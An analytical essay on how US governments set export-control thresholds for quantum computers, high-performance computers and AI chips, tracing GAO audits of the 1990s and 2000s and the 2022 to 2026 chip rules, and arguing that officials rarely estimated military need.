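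The guess is plausible only for a modest ordinary computer. Fully simulating n qubits requires storing 2^n numbers, usually at 16 bytes each. For 34 qubits that is about 275 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of one large server. For 45 qubits it is about 560 terabytes, and the largest supercomputers have more memory than that. If governments had wanted to control the machines that nobody could simulate, they would have started the controls at a somewhat higher number of qubits.

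*Export Restrictions for Quantum Computers* (2024), from Germany's national research network, DFN, offers another explanation for the limits, which Germany adopted in July 2024. It finds no valid official justification for them and points out that they cover machines too weak for any practical use. It suggests that governments probably fear what today's hardware could make possible later. This fits BIS's emphasis on machines that can be scaled up.

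More countries have since adopted the limits. States would normally have agreed on them through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which took over coordination of export controls after CoCom. But Russia is a member, and it has used its veto to block updates since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. The European Union therefore added quantum computers to its own list in 2025, in an update that the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* dates to 14 November. The EU published another annual update on 19 November 2026, according to AEB's *Check your material master*.

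The American limits appear not to have changed. *BIS Export Controls* (2026), by the law firm Miller & Chevalier, reviews the notable changes between January 2025 and June 2026, including a withdrawn rule on AI, a suspended rule on affiliated companies and looser controls on Syria.

### Thirty-four qubits and RSA-2048

Many systems protect their data with 2,048-bit RSA keys, so the number of qubits needed to break one is a natural measure of military need. In 2019, Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking one would take 20 million physical qubits running for eight hours. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (2025), Gidney reduced the estimate to under a million qubits running for less than a week. In *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026), Webster and colleagues reduced the number to under 100,000 with a different error-correction method,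 which needs connections between more distant qubits. All three estimates assume an error rate of 0.1%.

The estimated requirement fell by a factor of about 200 in seven years, without any improvement in the assumed error rate. Even the lowest estimate is nearly 3,000 times the 34 qubits at which the controls begin, and 50 times the 2,000 at which they cover every machine. The smallest controlled machines also make too many errors to factor a 2,048-bit number, which takes billions of operations. At an error rate of 0.01%, a mistake occurs about once every 10,000 operations.

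Yet a threshold for quantum codebreaking could make more sense than the one that Goodman and colleagues rejected for ordinary computers. A DES codebreaker could divide the work among separate personal computers, but Shor's method needs its qubits to work together, so 3,000 separate 34-qubit machines cannot replace one 100,000-qubit machine. A buyer would have to link them without destroying the quantum state they share, and BIS also controls the specially designed parts that would make such links. The minimum requirement therefore applies to a single connected machine, and a government can at least try to prevent its export.

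That would support a threshold in the tens of thousands of qubits, with a safety margin for better methods. A threshold of 34 qubits makes sense only as a way to delay rivals. A government that waited until someone could sell a codebreaking machine would have let its rivals buy, study and improve on every earlier model. If delay is the purpose, governments need to estimate how much sooner a rival would build a large machine after buying a small one. They have not published any such estimate.

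## The dispute over whether military needs were ever defined

In the late 1990s Congress asked the General Accounting Office (GAO) whether anyone in the government had estimated what other countries would gain from faster American computers. Senator Thad Cochran, who chaired a Governmental Affairs subcommittee, requested one review after American high-performance computers had turned up in the Russian and Chinese nuclear weapons complexes. Congress ordered another by law. GAO published both on 16 September 1998. By then the 1996 rule had reduced approved licences from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, while exports had grown about elevenfold. China had bought 77 computers and India 19, all without an individual licence.

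### What the auditors could not find

GAO reported that, except for nuclear weapons, no agency had identified how particular countries of concern would use high-performance computers, or at what performance level. When GAO asked officials at the Defense Department and elsewhere how specific countries would use them to develop missiles and chemical, biological and conventional weapons, the officials did not have the information. The Energy Department did study nuclear weapons uses, but its study appeared in June 1998, two and a half years after the rule.

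No one had assessed the threat before the rule took effect. A former deputy assistant secretary of defense told GAO that the department had not done a threat assessment because no one had assigned it one. The government had instead sorted countries into tiers by six criteria, none of which concerned what a country could do with a given amount of computing. Scientists at the national laboratories had already gathered information on how countries of concern could use fast computers in nuclear weapons work, but the Commerce Department said this information played no part in the decision.

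This mattered because the government had announced that the new rule would match the controls to the risk at each destination. GAO thought officials could not do that without knowing how each country would use the computers, at what speeds, and how those uses would threaten the United States. GAO was also dissatisfied with the other half of the government's reasoning, that some computers were uncontrollable. It argued that such a claim requires sales data, an estimate of enforcement costs and a comparison with other ways of controlling the computers, none of which the Commerce Department had.

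The National Security Council refused to give GAO the analyses that agencies had used in their final discussions, so those analyses could have included a threat assessment that the auditors never saw. This is unlikely, since Defense Department officials and the Stanford studies' principal author both told the auditors that nobody had made one. GAO did not say what the limit should have been. Harold Johnson, who presented the findings, told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that his team had examined only how the government reached its decision and how good its information was.

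### The choke-point argument

William Reinsch, answering for the Commerce Department at the same hearing, argued in *Testimony of William A. Reinsch* (1998) that computers "are not a choke point for military production", meaning that a country does not need fast ones to make modern weapons. American engineers had built the tanks, aircraft, missiles and ships then in service with computers of less than 1,000 MTOPS. Above a few hundred MTOPS, he said, extra computing made no significant difference to designing and manufacturing weapons, but software skills, manufacturing techniques, experience and good test data did. He also pointed out that none of the three international groups that restrict trade in missile, nuclear, and chemical and biological weapons technology thought computers important enough to control.

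Reinsch allowed for exceptions. He said precise weather forecasting, the simulation of flowing air and water, and particle dynamics needed a great deal of computing, and that the policy tried to protect such applications where it could. But he doubted it could do so at most computer speeds. Weapons laboratories in hostile states had skilled staff, money and government support, and he did not expect to stop them from secretly obtaining computers much below 10,000 MTOPS.

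GAO asked the Commerce Department for the research behind these claims and received only a reference to the 1995 Stanford study. To counter Commerce, GAO cited the Defense Department's Militarily Critical Technologies List, which the export law requires. The list described high-performance computing as an enabling technology for modern warfare that was also important for weapons of mass destruction. GAO added that no law or regulation made a choke point the test for reviewing exports to sensitive buyers.

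The auditors were right about the law, but the two departments contradicted each other less than the auditors suggested. A fast computer can help a weapons designer a great deal even if the designer could manage without one. Reinsch accepted that fast computers brought "some incremental benefit". His test, whether the computer is indispensable, suits a policy of denial. Neither department had estimated how much time or quality a rival would lose without fast computers, which a policy of delay requires.

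Reinsch's argument from older weapons also has some merit. If American engineers designed a missile with an 800-MTOPS computer, then 800 MTOPS was enough, at least for people with their experience and test data. But it does not follow that a slower computer would have failed, or that a faster one would not help with the next missile.

The Defense Department told GAO that it had "considered" the risks in 1995, and that it had identified many American military applications and the computing power they required, which helped to set the new limits. GAO replied that this work did not address particular countries of concern, and that the department had produced no new documents showing how it considered the risks. The department's slides for an October 1995 briefing to a House committee drew almost entirely on the Stanford study. American experience is a reasonable place to start, because a Chinese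 engineer simulating a submarine has to solve much the same equations, but it does not show whether China was working on such a submarine or what it could already do with the computers it had.

### Three questions for the President

Congress had meanwhile tried to force an analysis. Under the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998, which became law in November 1997, a President who raised the limit for tier 3 countries had to send Congress a justification that answered at least three questions, as GAO sets them out:

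- To what extent can buyers get computers between the old limit and the new one from other countries?
- What are all the potential uses of military significance for computers at the new level?
- How would those uses affect American national security?

When the Clinton administration raised both tier 3 limits in July 1999, it told Congress that the armed forces used computers of every speed in virtually all their work, so no limit could exclude every significant military use. It also accepted that the computers used for a task do not show how much computing the task requires. Computers between the old and new limits had military uses that included advanced aircraft design, radar and sensors for detecting submarines. The administration conceded that it would have had to keep controlling these computers if they had not been so widely available.

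GAO accepted this as an answer about military uses, but found nothing on how such uses in other countries would affect American security. The administration had written about the computer industry instead. The Defense and Commerce departments defended this choice by saying that the armed forces depended on American computer makers, so the most serious security question was whether those companies could keep their share of the world market and stay ahead technically. This is a real security interest, but Congress had asked about foreign armies. The departments' argument also does little to explain why sales to tier 3 countries needed fewer licences, since these countries accounted for only about 6 percent of American exports of such computers in 1996 and 1997.

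Officials based the new limits on commercial products. In three reports, GAO traced the levels announced in 1999, 2000 and 2002 to specific computers.

| Announced | Limit (MTOPS) | Computer that officials had in mind |
|---|---|---|
| July 1999 | 6,500 | Four Pentium processors, 6,250 MTOPS, expected by July 2000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Eight Pentium processors, 12,251 MTOPS, expected by July 2000 |
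| August 2000 | 28,000 | Eight newer processors, 26,000 MTOPS, expected in early 2001 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 32 Itanium processors, nearly 190,000 MTOPS, expected in early 2002 |

In each case the limit lies just above the rating of a machine that was not yet widely on sale. This was a sensible way to set a limit if manufacturers were about to sell these machines in uncontrollable numbers, but in 1999 the evidence for that was mixed. The Defense Department said that companies would make millions of computers with four and eight processors. An industry study that the department had used forecast sales in 2000 of about 550,000 four-processor machines and fewer than 200,000 eight-processor machines. GAO could not judge whether such numbers were too large to control, because nobody had defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable". It asked the Commerce Department to define the terms,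 and Commerce replied that they required judgement.

### What the official tables list

On 28 February 2000 Johnson testified for GAO before the Senate Armed Services Committee, four weeks after the administration had announced that it would raise the limits again. He said that the executive branch had still not "clearly articulated" which security interests the limits protected. He wanted to know, for example, whether the United States meant to keep a lead in the computers inside deployed weapons, such as air defence radars, or in those that researchers use to develop new weapons, since the two aims might need different strategies. He also told the senators that the significant concerns might lie above the existing limits, so an analysis would not necessarily lead to stricter controls.

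He attached a table of military applications from the two Stanford studies. Selected rows appear below, with the date the government announced a limit higher than these figures for military buyers in tier 3.

| Computing power (MTOPS) | Application | Limit passed it |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 to 6,000 | Strike aircraft design; detecting submarines without sound | July 1999 |
| 8,000 to 9,000 | Modelling the seabed in shallow water; infrared search and tracking for ships | February 2000 |
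| 15,500 to 17,500 | Turbulence around aircraft in extreme conditions | August 2000 |
| 20,000 to 22,000 | Weather forecasting; blast effects on underground structures; advanced aircraft design | August 2000 |
| 24,000 or more | Developing templates for automatic target recognition | August 2000 |
| About 120,000 | Processing signals from several lines of towed underwater microphones | January 2002 |

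Within two and a half years, the limit exceeded every level in this list. Johnson used the table to show what the government was giving up. He told the committee that engineers had designed the Joint Strike Fighter on computers of 4,000 to 6,000 MTOPS, and that military buyers in Russia and China could now get such computers without a licence.

The table does not show that much. Its heading describes the figures as the performance of computers that "support" the applications, which for many rows means the computers that Americans were using. In a similar table from November 1999, GAO lists global and regional weather work at 10,000 to 12,000 MTOPS and weather forecasting again at 20,000 to 22,000. Aircraft design also appears at two levels, about 15,000 MTOPS apart. If these figures were minimum requirements, a weather forecast would need both 10,000 and 20,000 MTOPS. They make more sense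 as a record of the machines that different teams had for working on slightly different versions of a problem. The researchers who compiled the data had cautioned, as GAO itself noted that December, that a problem solved on one machine might also be solvable on a slower one.

### Twenty-two uses out of 172

The administration sent Congress two more justifications in 2000, and in December GAO compared the second with the data behind it. The 1998 Stanford study had identified 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, the new limit. The President's justification mentioned 22 of them. Forty-seven of the 172 ran on computers between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range that the August decision had opened to civilian buyers in tier 3. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which wrote this part of the justification, had covered three of the study's ten categories of application.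 Its officials said they lacked the resources to do their own review.

This omission is the clearest failure in the record, because the government had paid for the study that contained the missing information. Copying out the other 150 applications would have satisfied more of the statute with almost no effort, but Congress would have learned little about the danger, since the list covered American work.

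In discussing the effects, the administration wrote that most tier 2 and tier 3 countries had little or no experience with such applications and were unlikely to divert computers to them. The exceptions were Russia and China, which had the expertise to use fast computers to develop submarines and advanced aircraft, but the administration did not say how much the computers newly freed from controls would help them. It did not mention India, where GAO had found organisations that used high-performance computers for military purposes and were on the Commerce Department's list of risky buyers. Defense officials cited the 1998 Stanford study as the basis for their statements about other countries, although its authors had said they lacked the information to judge this.

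The Defense Department rejected the criticism. It said that military work that benefited from high-performance computing was "almost ubiquitous" and that the President's examples were enough to show this. GAO also found that engineers could link ordinary computers into clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS, well above the new limit, and concluded that controls on individual machines were ineffective. GAO still asked for an assessment of foreign military uses. If the United States could not keep the computers from its rivals, the armed forces had more reason to learn what they might have to counter.

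In January 2001, a month after this report, the government raised the limit to 85,000 MTOPS. GAO testified on computer exports again that March, under the title *Inadequate Justification for Relaxation of Computer Controls Demonstrates Need for Comprehensive Study*.

### The rise to 190,000 MTOPS

The Bush administration justified the next rise, announced in January 2002, by predicting that servers with 32 Itanium processors would be widely available within months. It named ten companies, but when GAO contacted them, it found in May that only one, Unisys, was making such a server. Some of the others planned to start in 2003 or later, and some had no plans to. Commerce Department officials had not formally studied foreign supply because, they said, the industry had made its case informally. The case came in a letter from the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, and one of the coalition's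 two chairmen was the director of government affairs at Unisys. The department said that the letter was not the only reason for its review, and that most other countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement wanted to stop controlling computers altogether.

Defense officials told GAO that the market and the administration's view of what it could control, not military applications, had determined the level of 190,000 MTOPS. The department kept no inventory of the applications that mattered to national security. Its officials questioned whether an inventory would be useful and thought it might be impossible to compile.

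GAO calculated from the department's data that computers of up to 190,000 MTOPS met 98 percent of the American military's computing requirements. It concluded that the government should have assessed the danger before freeing such computers for export. The State Department argued instead that if nearly all military work ran on computers below the limit, the auditors should have asked what any remaining controls could achieve. Neither conclusion follows from the percentage alone, because the decision affected only computers between 85,000 and 190,000 MTOPS, and the figure does not separate work that needed a computer in that range from work that could already run on slower ones.

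The State Department made the best case for the administration. It admitted that the justification had gaps but denied that they changed the result. It argued that most weapons design, including nuclear work, did not need real-time results. Other countries had long done this work on uncontrolled computers and would continue to, though it "may take slightly longer". They could also link those computers together, and the department thought some of the controlled countries might be among the best at this. Within the Defense Department, two offices believed that linked computers had made all the controls ineffective, but two agencies believed that countries of concern still had serious trouble building them.

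Congress had asked for estimates like "slightly longer", but the State Department gave no figures for this one. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency had been more concerned. In April 2001 it reported to Congress that faster computers shorten the time a weapons programme needs to reach full-scale testing, and make possible some studies that slower computers cannot do. It judged that machines of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to Chinese designers. The justification for 190,000 MTOPS, as GAO describes it, did not discuss how useful the computers would be to China or Russia.

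### "Impractical"

In February 2006 the administration replaced MTOPS with a new unit, weighted teraflops, and set the limit at 0.75. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the answers to all three questions were again incomplete. Officials had judged what was available abroad partly from a public ranking of the world's 500 most powerful computers, whose compilers rely on information from owners and manufacturers. They had compared the ranking with American test results, but could not document how they got from these data to 0.75.

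Officials had again given examples of military uses. They could have told Congress about the 29 computers that the Commerce Department had licensed, with extensive conditions, since the limit rose in 2002. Under the new limit, 28 of them would have needed no licence, even for China or Russia. The Defense Department objected that a computer lasts only three to six years, so many of the 29 were already obsolete or soon would be. GAO answered that a computer the American government has outgrown may still be useful to another country's armed forces.

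Beth McCormick, acting director of the Pentagon agency responsible for technology security, then argued that a comprehensive analysis of all military applications and their effects was "impractical" because there were so many applications and computing changed so fast. Her department had instead looked at 94 high-performance computers that the government was using for military and nuclear research in 2004. She wrote that the controls could not prevent an adversary from doing military work and could only limit its access to the most efficient and reliable machines. GAO replied that the administration had neither told Congress that the requirement was impractical nor asked for it to be changed.

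### Was there a need to find?

McCormick's objection is strong if the statute is read literally. In 2000 there were 172 known applications and 52 countries in tier 3, which makes nearly 9,000 combinations, and "all potential uses" would also include applications that nobody had thought of yet. But analysts did not need to study every combination, such as Cambodia's use of a program for designing submarines. The August 2000 decision newly gave civilian buyers access to computers in a performance range with 47 known applications. For Russia, China, India and Pakistan, that makes 188 combinations, many of which analysts could have dismissed quickly.

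The Energy Department finished the nuclear study in about six months, which shows that an agency could do this kind of work when ordered to. The Defense Department's study of other weapons, which a House committee had ordered at the same time, was still unfinished in September 1998. GAO said this was partly because the Commerce Department had been slow to send information. Nuclear weapons were admittedly easier to study, since there were only a few foreign programmes to consider and one department knew the physics. In 2006 GAO reported that the executive branch had still not carried out GAO's recommendation, first made in 1998, for a wider threat assessment.

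However, the Defense Department probably could not have identified a fixed requirement even with unlimited time. Its officials told GAO that the computing power people apply to a problem depends on how much they have, and that they solve the problem faster with more. GAO had asked "at what performance levels" countries would use the computers, as if each application required a specific level, but most applications other than real-time tasks did not.

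Analysts can assess how a faster computer would affect national security without defining a fixed requirement. They can estimate how many months it would save a Chinese design team, or how much quieter a submarine might become, even if the team could manage with a slower computer. The Energy Department reasoned this way when it wrote about shorter design times. The rest of the government was right that no single number could represent military need, but it treated this as a reason to skip an estimate it could have made.

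Such an estimate could have changed the limit only for computers the government could still control, and in January 2002 there probably were some. Only one company was making the server officials had based the new limit on. According to GAO, the Commerce Department received 16 licence applications in 2001 for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved 15, including six for sales to China. With so few applications, keeping the old limit for another year would have cost the industry little, and even a modest estimate of the military benefit to China might have justified doing so.

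## The 2022 supercomputer and AI chip controls

The American limit on exports of whole computers kept rising after 2006. A comment summarised in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) put it at 29 weighted teraflops, soon to be 70, compared with 0.75 in 2006. By then the military argument for controlling computers had returned. Officials applied it first to particular Chinese buyers, and later to machines and chips above a certain speed.

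### Listing the buyers

In February 2015 the Commerce Department added four Chinese organisations to its Entity List, which names foreign buyers that American firms may not supply without a licence. They were the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which belongs to the Chinese military, and the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. NUDT had used American processors to build two supercomputers, TianHe-1A and TianHe-2. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), officials believed the machines were used for "nuclear explosive activities".

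Officials can list a buyer without estimating how much computing its work needs. A committee from several departments needs only "specific and articulable facts" suggesting that the organisation is acting against American security. For these buyers, the restriction covers everything subject to American export rules, so even a slow processor needs a licence.

The method fails if the buyer changes its name. The Commerce Department reported in *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) that NUDT had continued to buy goods under another name, using four addresses that were not on the list. The department also noted that Sugon, a Chinese computer maker, had publicly acknowledged various military uses and customers for its fast machines.

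In April 2021 BIS listed four more supercomputing centres, in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou, and three organisations that design chips. It later wrote that the types of computing facilities found at these organisations are used to design stealth technology, space planes, nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. Because this statement is about types of facilities, it does not establish what a particular centre, such as the one in Zhengzhou, was doing.

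Many supercomputer parts that rely on American technology are made in other countries, and an ordinary listing did not cover them. In October 2022 BIS extended the restrictions on 28 of the listed organisations, including NUDT and seven supercomputing centres, to cover such parts.

### One hundred petaflops in 41,600 cubic feet

In the same rule, released on 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security returned to using a performance threshold. It defined a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflops in double precision (64-bit numbers), or 200 in single precision (32-bit numbers), within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is a quadrillion (10^15) arithmetic operations per second. That volume is about 1,180 cubic metres, roughly that of a hall 20 metres square with a three-metre ceiling.

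The volume limit addresses a problem Goodman and colleagues faced in 1995, when they left networks of workstations out of their lower bound because the connections were so slow. BIS explained that it meant thousands of processors working in parallel in one place, not computers connected over long distances by the internet. Read literally, the definition also exempts a fast machine that takes up a lot of room. For example, a 150-petaflop system spread evenly over 80,000 cubic feet would have only 78 petaflops in any 41,600 cubic feet.

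The 2022 threshold mainly affects components, whereas the thresholds of the 1990s determined which computers a firm could sell. An exporter needs a licence for chips and many other goods if it knows that they will go into a supercomputer in China or help someone to run or repair one, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. One commenter complained that this could block the sale of an ordinary laptop. Another pointed out that a Chinese operator could buy a smaller machine and quietly upgrade it past the threshold, as owners of the Silicon Graphics PowerChallenge could in the 1990s. BIS answered that it would keep adding supercomputing organisations to the Entity List, so enforcing the threshold still depends largely on knowing who the buyer is.

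### Comparison with the nuclear estimates

One hundred petaflops, or 10^17 operations per second, is 100 billion MTOPS if each operation counts as one theoretical operation. This is about 70 million times the rating of the workstation that the Energy Department thought adequate for "fairly robust" weapons simulations in 1995. It is also 100,000 times the one million MTOPS that the Cox Committee gave as the level for making major changes to Chinese warheads without tests, and 1,000 times what the United States aimed to have by 2004 for maintaining its own stockpile.

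The conversion is approximate because the MTOPS formula discounted every processor after the fastest one, by an amount that depended on how it was connected. A machine with tens of thousands of processors would therefore have scored below the sum of its processors' ratings. But even a 99 percent discount would leave the threshold at 1,000 times the Cox Committee's figure.

If those estimates were even roughly right, nuclear weapons work does not require 100 petaflops. The 2015 listings support this conclusion without any conversion. The two machines that officials had linked to nuclear weapons, TianHe-1A and TianHe-2, had theoretical peaks of about 4.7 and 55 petaflops, so neither was fast enough to count as a supercomputer under the 2022 definition.

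The 100-petaflop figure is closer to what China already had. In the public ranking of the world's 500 fastest computers, the two leading Chinese systems of 2022 had peaks of about 101 and 125 petaflops. BIS may have chosen the threshold so that it just included them, but it did not give this as its reason, and 100 is also a round number.

### A limit for single chips

BIS expected the supercomputer control to produce about five extra licence applications a year, and the new control on chips about 1,600. In the 2022 version, a chip needed a licence for China if it met two conditions:

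- the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, came to 4,800 or more;
- it could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second with other chips.

The second condition matters for AI because developers train large models on many chips at once, and the chips constantly exchange results.

Many developers trained AI models on the A100, a chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2020. It performs up to 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links carry 600 gigabytes per second. The A100 exceeded the first limit by 4 percent and met the second exactly. Nvidia then made a version for China, the A800, with the same arithmetic speed but links of 400 gigabytes per second, which it could sell without a licence.

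BIS closed this gap in October 2023. According to a law firm's summary in National Law Review (2023), it dropped the condition about links. BIS wrote in one reply to commenters that it had kept the condition, but the A800 now needs a licence, which fits the law firm's account. BIS also renamed the score "total processing performance" (TPP) and defined it more clearly, because commenters had complained that the industry had no agreed meaning for an "operation". It added a density measure, TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to cover smaller chips that a buyer could combine. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 came under the strictest control if its density was 5.92 or more. The A100 measures 826 square millimetres, so its density is 6.04, again just above the threshold.

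The score depends heavily on the length of the numbers used in the calculation. On 64-bit numbers, the A100 performs at most 19.5 trillion operations per second, which gives it a score of 1,248, about a quarter of the limit. It is controlled because exporters must use a chip's highest score, and AI chips score highest on the shorter numbers that suit neural networks. Physical simulations of the kind weapons laboratories run have traditionally used 64-bit arithmetic, so concern about nuclear weapons design fits the way BIS measured supercomputers much better than the way it measured chips.

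### Looking for a calculation behind the numbers

In 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that China was using advanced computers "to improve calculations in weapons design and testing", including for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also mentioned the analysis of battlefield effects, faster military planning and logistics, radar, jamming, signals intelligence and the surveillance of citizens. The list is longer than President Bush's in 1992, but BIS likewise did not state how much computing any of the uses required.

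In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded to several commenters who had asked for more explanation. One asked it to identify its actual concern about supercomputers. BIS replied that the definition contained "clear technical parameters" and that the 2022 rule had identified the concerns about systems operating "at these levels". This answer is circular because it does not explain the reason for those levels. Another commenter asked BIS to publish its justifications for controls on chips and computers. BIS said that it tried to share the background with its technical advisory committees, particularly in closed sessions. A calculation may therefore exist that outsiders have not seen, as with the quantum computer limits of 2024, but BIS did not offer one to the commenters.

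Existing products explain the chip limits better. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out in *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022) that the rule followed notices in late August 2022 restricting exports by Nvidia and its competitor AMD. One limit is 4 percent below the A100's score and another exactly equals its link speed. A study of missiles or warheads would be unlikely to produce both figures independently. The evidence is circumstantial, but officials had also based the limits of 1999 to 2002 on specific commercial computers, setting each limit just above a machine they were willing to release. In 2022 they apparently set the limits at or just below the specifications of a chip they wanted to hold back.

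A limit based on a product could still be right if chips like the A100 make a large difference to military capability. One commenter cited research that Chinese weapons rely mainly on older chips made in China. BIS accepted that this might be true of some weapons, but called advanced chips "critical" for hypersonic missiles and for the supercomputers used to design weapons of mass destruction. In 1998 William Reinsch, speaking for the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, had told the Senate that computers were not a choke point for military production. Both statements may have been correct at the time, since weapons and computers changed greatly over those 25 years. But BIS did not explain what a Chinese missile designer could do with an A100 that they couldn't do with chips from a few years earlier.

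### Controlling a general-purpose technology

BIS's answer to this objection is that AI can help with almost anything a modern military does. The same chips can train models that sort satellite images, write software, plan deliveries and assist engineers who design missiles. Officials then only have to argue that better chips produce better models and that better models help with many tasks, without proving that any one task requires an A100. BIS reasoned this way in 2023, when it wrote that AI models trained on advanced chips could improve the design and use of weapons. It also cited China's policy of military-civil fusion, which removes barriers between civilian and military industry, making it hard to tell which buyers are purely civilian.

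Gregory Allen, who helped to develop AI weapons at the Pentagon, describes the danger in similarly general terms. He believes that advanced American chips could threaten US military superiority if they reach China (Martin and Al-Waheidi, 2026, *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert*).

The argument is flawed because it supports a limit at any level. Slower chips can also train useful models, though the models must be smaller or the training must take longer. In 1999 the Clinton administration used nearly the same premise, that computers of every speed have military uses, to justify looser controls.

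Under the Stanford framework, if there are worthwhile military applications at every speed, the control threshold has to be at the lower bound of controllability, because one of those applications lies immediately above it. The controls then extend down to whatever China can make for itself or buy elsewhere. Officials would still need to know what China can make, but they would no longer need to estimate how much computing its weapons require.

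American policy moved close to this position. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States could no longer aim to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" and needed "as large a lead as possible". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described the 2022 controls as consistent with that policy. This goal sets no target size, so officials cannot tell when the lead is large enough or how much civilian trade to give up for a slightly larger one. BIS did set some limits, for example by leaving out routers, switches and other telecommunications equipment, but it justified them by the value of civilian trade.

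### What military-linked buyers did with the chips

Chinese procurement records give some idea of why organisations with military ties want American chips. Reuters reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026, and its findings appear in AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). The university, Northwestern Polytechnical in Xian, researches military aircraft, missiles and satellites and has been on the Entity List since 2001. Three of its departments obtained the following:

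| Department | What it obtained | Price (yuan) | Recorded purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management school | Two H200 chips | 874,700 | None reported |
| Cybersecurity school | Seven-month use of servers with eight H200s each, under two contracts | 882,700 in total | Fine-tuning AI models and reinforcement learning |
| Another institute | Computing services requiring at least 24 A100s | 375,000 | Structural and fluid-dynamics simulations |

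The H200 is a later and faster Nvidia chip. Fine-tuning adapts an existing AI model to a particular task, and reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results. The cybersecurity school could have used either for attack, defence or ordinary research. Fluid-dynamics simulations are closer to the applications in the Stanford studies because engineers use them to design aircraft and missiles, but engineers also use them to design cars and turbines. The records show that the university got around the controls, but not whether any of the chips contributed to a weapon.

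The simulation contract, for which the institute paid the equivalent of about $55,000, also shows how much computing power has grown since the 1990s. Depending on which of the chip's circuits a program can use, 24 A100s perform about 230 to 470 trillion double-precision operations per second. That is less than half a percent of the supercomputer threshold but, on the same loose conversion, a few hundred times the million MTOPS that the Cox Committee thought China would need for its most demanding warhead simulations.

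Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) reports a smaller purchase by one of the supercomputing centres listed in 2021. In June 2026, the Jinan centre awarded a contract worth about $22,000 for Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics cards and DGX Spark desktop computers. The contract notice does not specify whether the cards were the standard version, which needs a licence for China, or a slower one that Nvidia makes for the Chinese market. Nvidia sells the DGX Spark in China, but cannot lawfully sell it to a listed buyer without a licence. Such a small order for desktop equipment is evidence of poor enforcement, but provides little evidence of a nuclear weapons programme.

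In November 2026 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, wrote that China's military was seeking advanced Nvidia chips for AI-enabled weapons while Chinese-made processors continued to lag, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026). Stan (2026), in *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips*, adds that export controls are keeping that military behind. If so, the controls cause some delay, but to choose a threshold on that basis, officials would also need to know how long the delay is and how it changes with the speed of the chips they restrict.

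### Which chips may go to China

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed the limit for China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it no longer presumes that it will refuse a licence for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the rate at which the chip reads and writes its main memory) below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and instead reviews these applications case by case.

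This time BIS named the products it had in mind: the H200 and its equivalents, less advanced chips, and AMD's MI325X. The H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the 2022 limit. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the new limit. A chip also had to be on sale already in the United States when BIS published the rule.

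BIS gave different reasons than it had in 2022, writing that the change would help preserve American technological superiority and the security benefits of leadership in AI. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia at the time, had argued that sales to China would keep Chinese customers reliant on American technology. Some members of Congress objected that the chips could speed up China's work on weapons design and intelligence analysis. In explaining the new limits, BIS did not estimate what the Chinese military would gain from an H200. The argument for "as large a lead as possible" does not support the change either, since Chinese chips were still behind.

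The conditions are more about supply than weapons. An exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from American customers. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must screen its customers to prevent prohibited users from accessing the chips remotely. Military buyers remain excluded.

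This last condition limits total computing power, not only the speed of each chip. That makes sense for AI because developers combine many chips. About 1,500 to 3,000 H200s have a combined peak of 100 petaflops in double precision, enough for a supercomputer under the 2022 definition. But the permitted quantity rises with American sales, regardless of what the Chinese military could do with the chips. If American customers bought a million H200s, Chinese customers could buy up to 500,000.

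Since 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries, wherever those companies are (Hogan Lovells, *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*, 2026). In May 2025 the government announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, which had required licences for advanced chips across most of the world. Some exporters may have concluded that they could now freely supply Chinese companies operating abroad, but Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) guidance of 31 May clarified that the 2023 requirement still applies.

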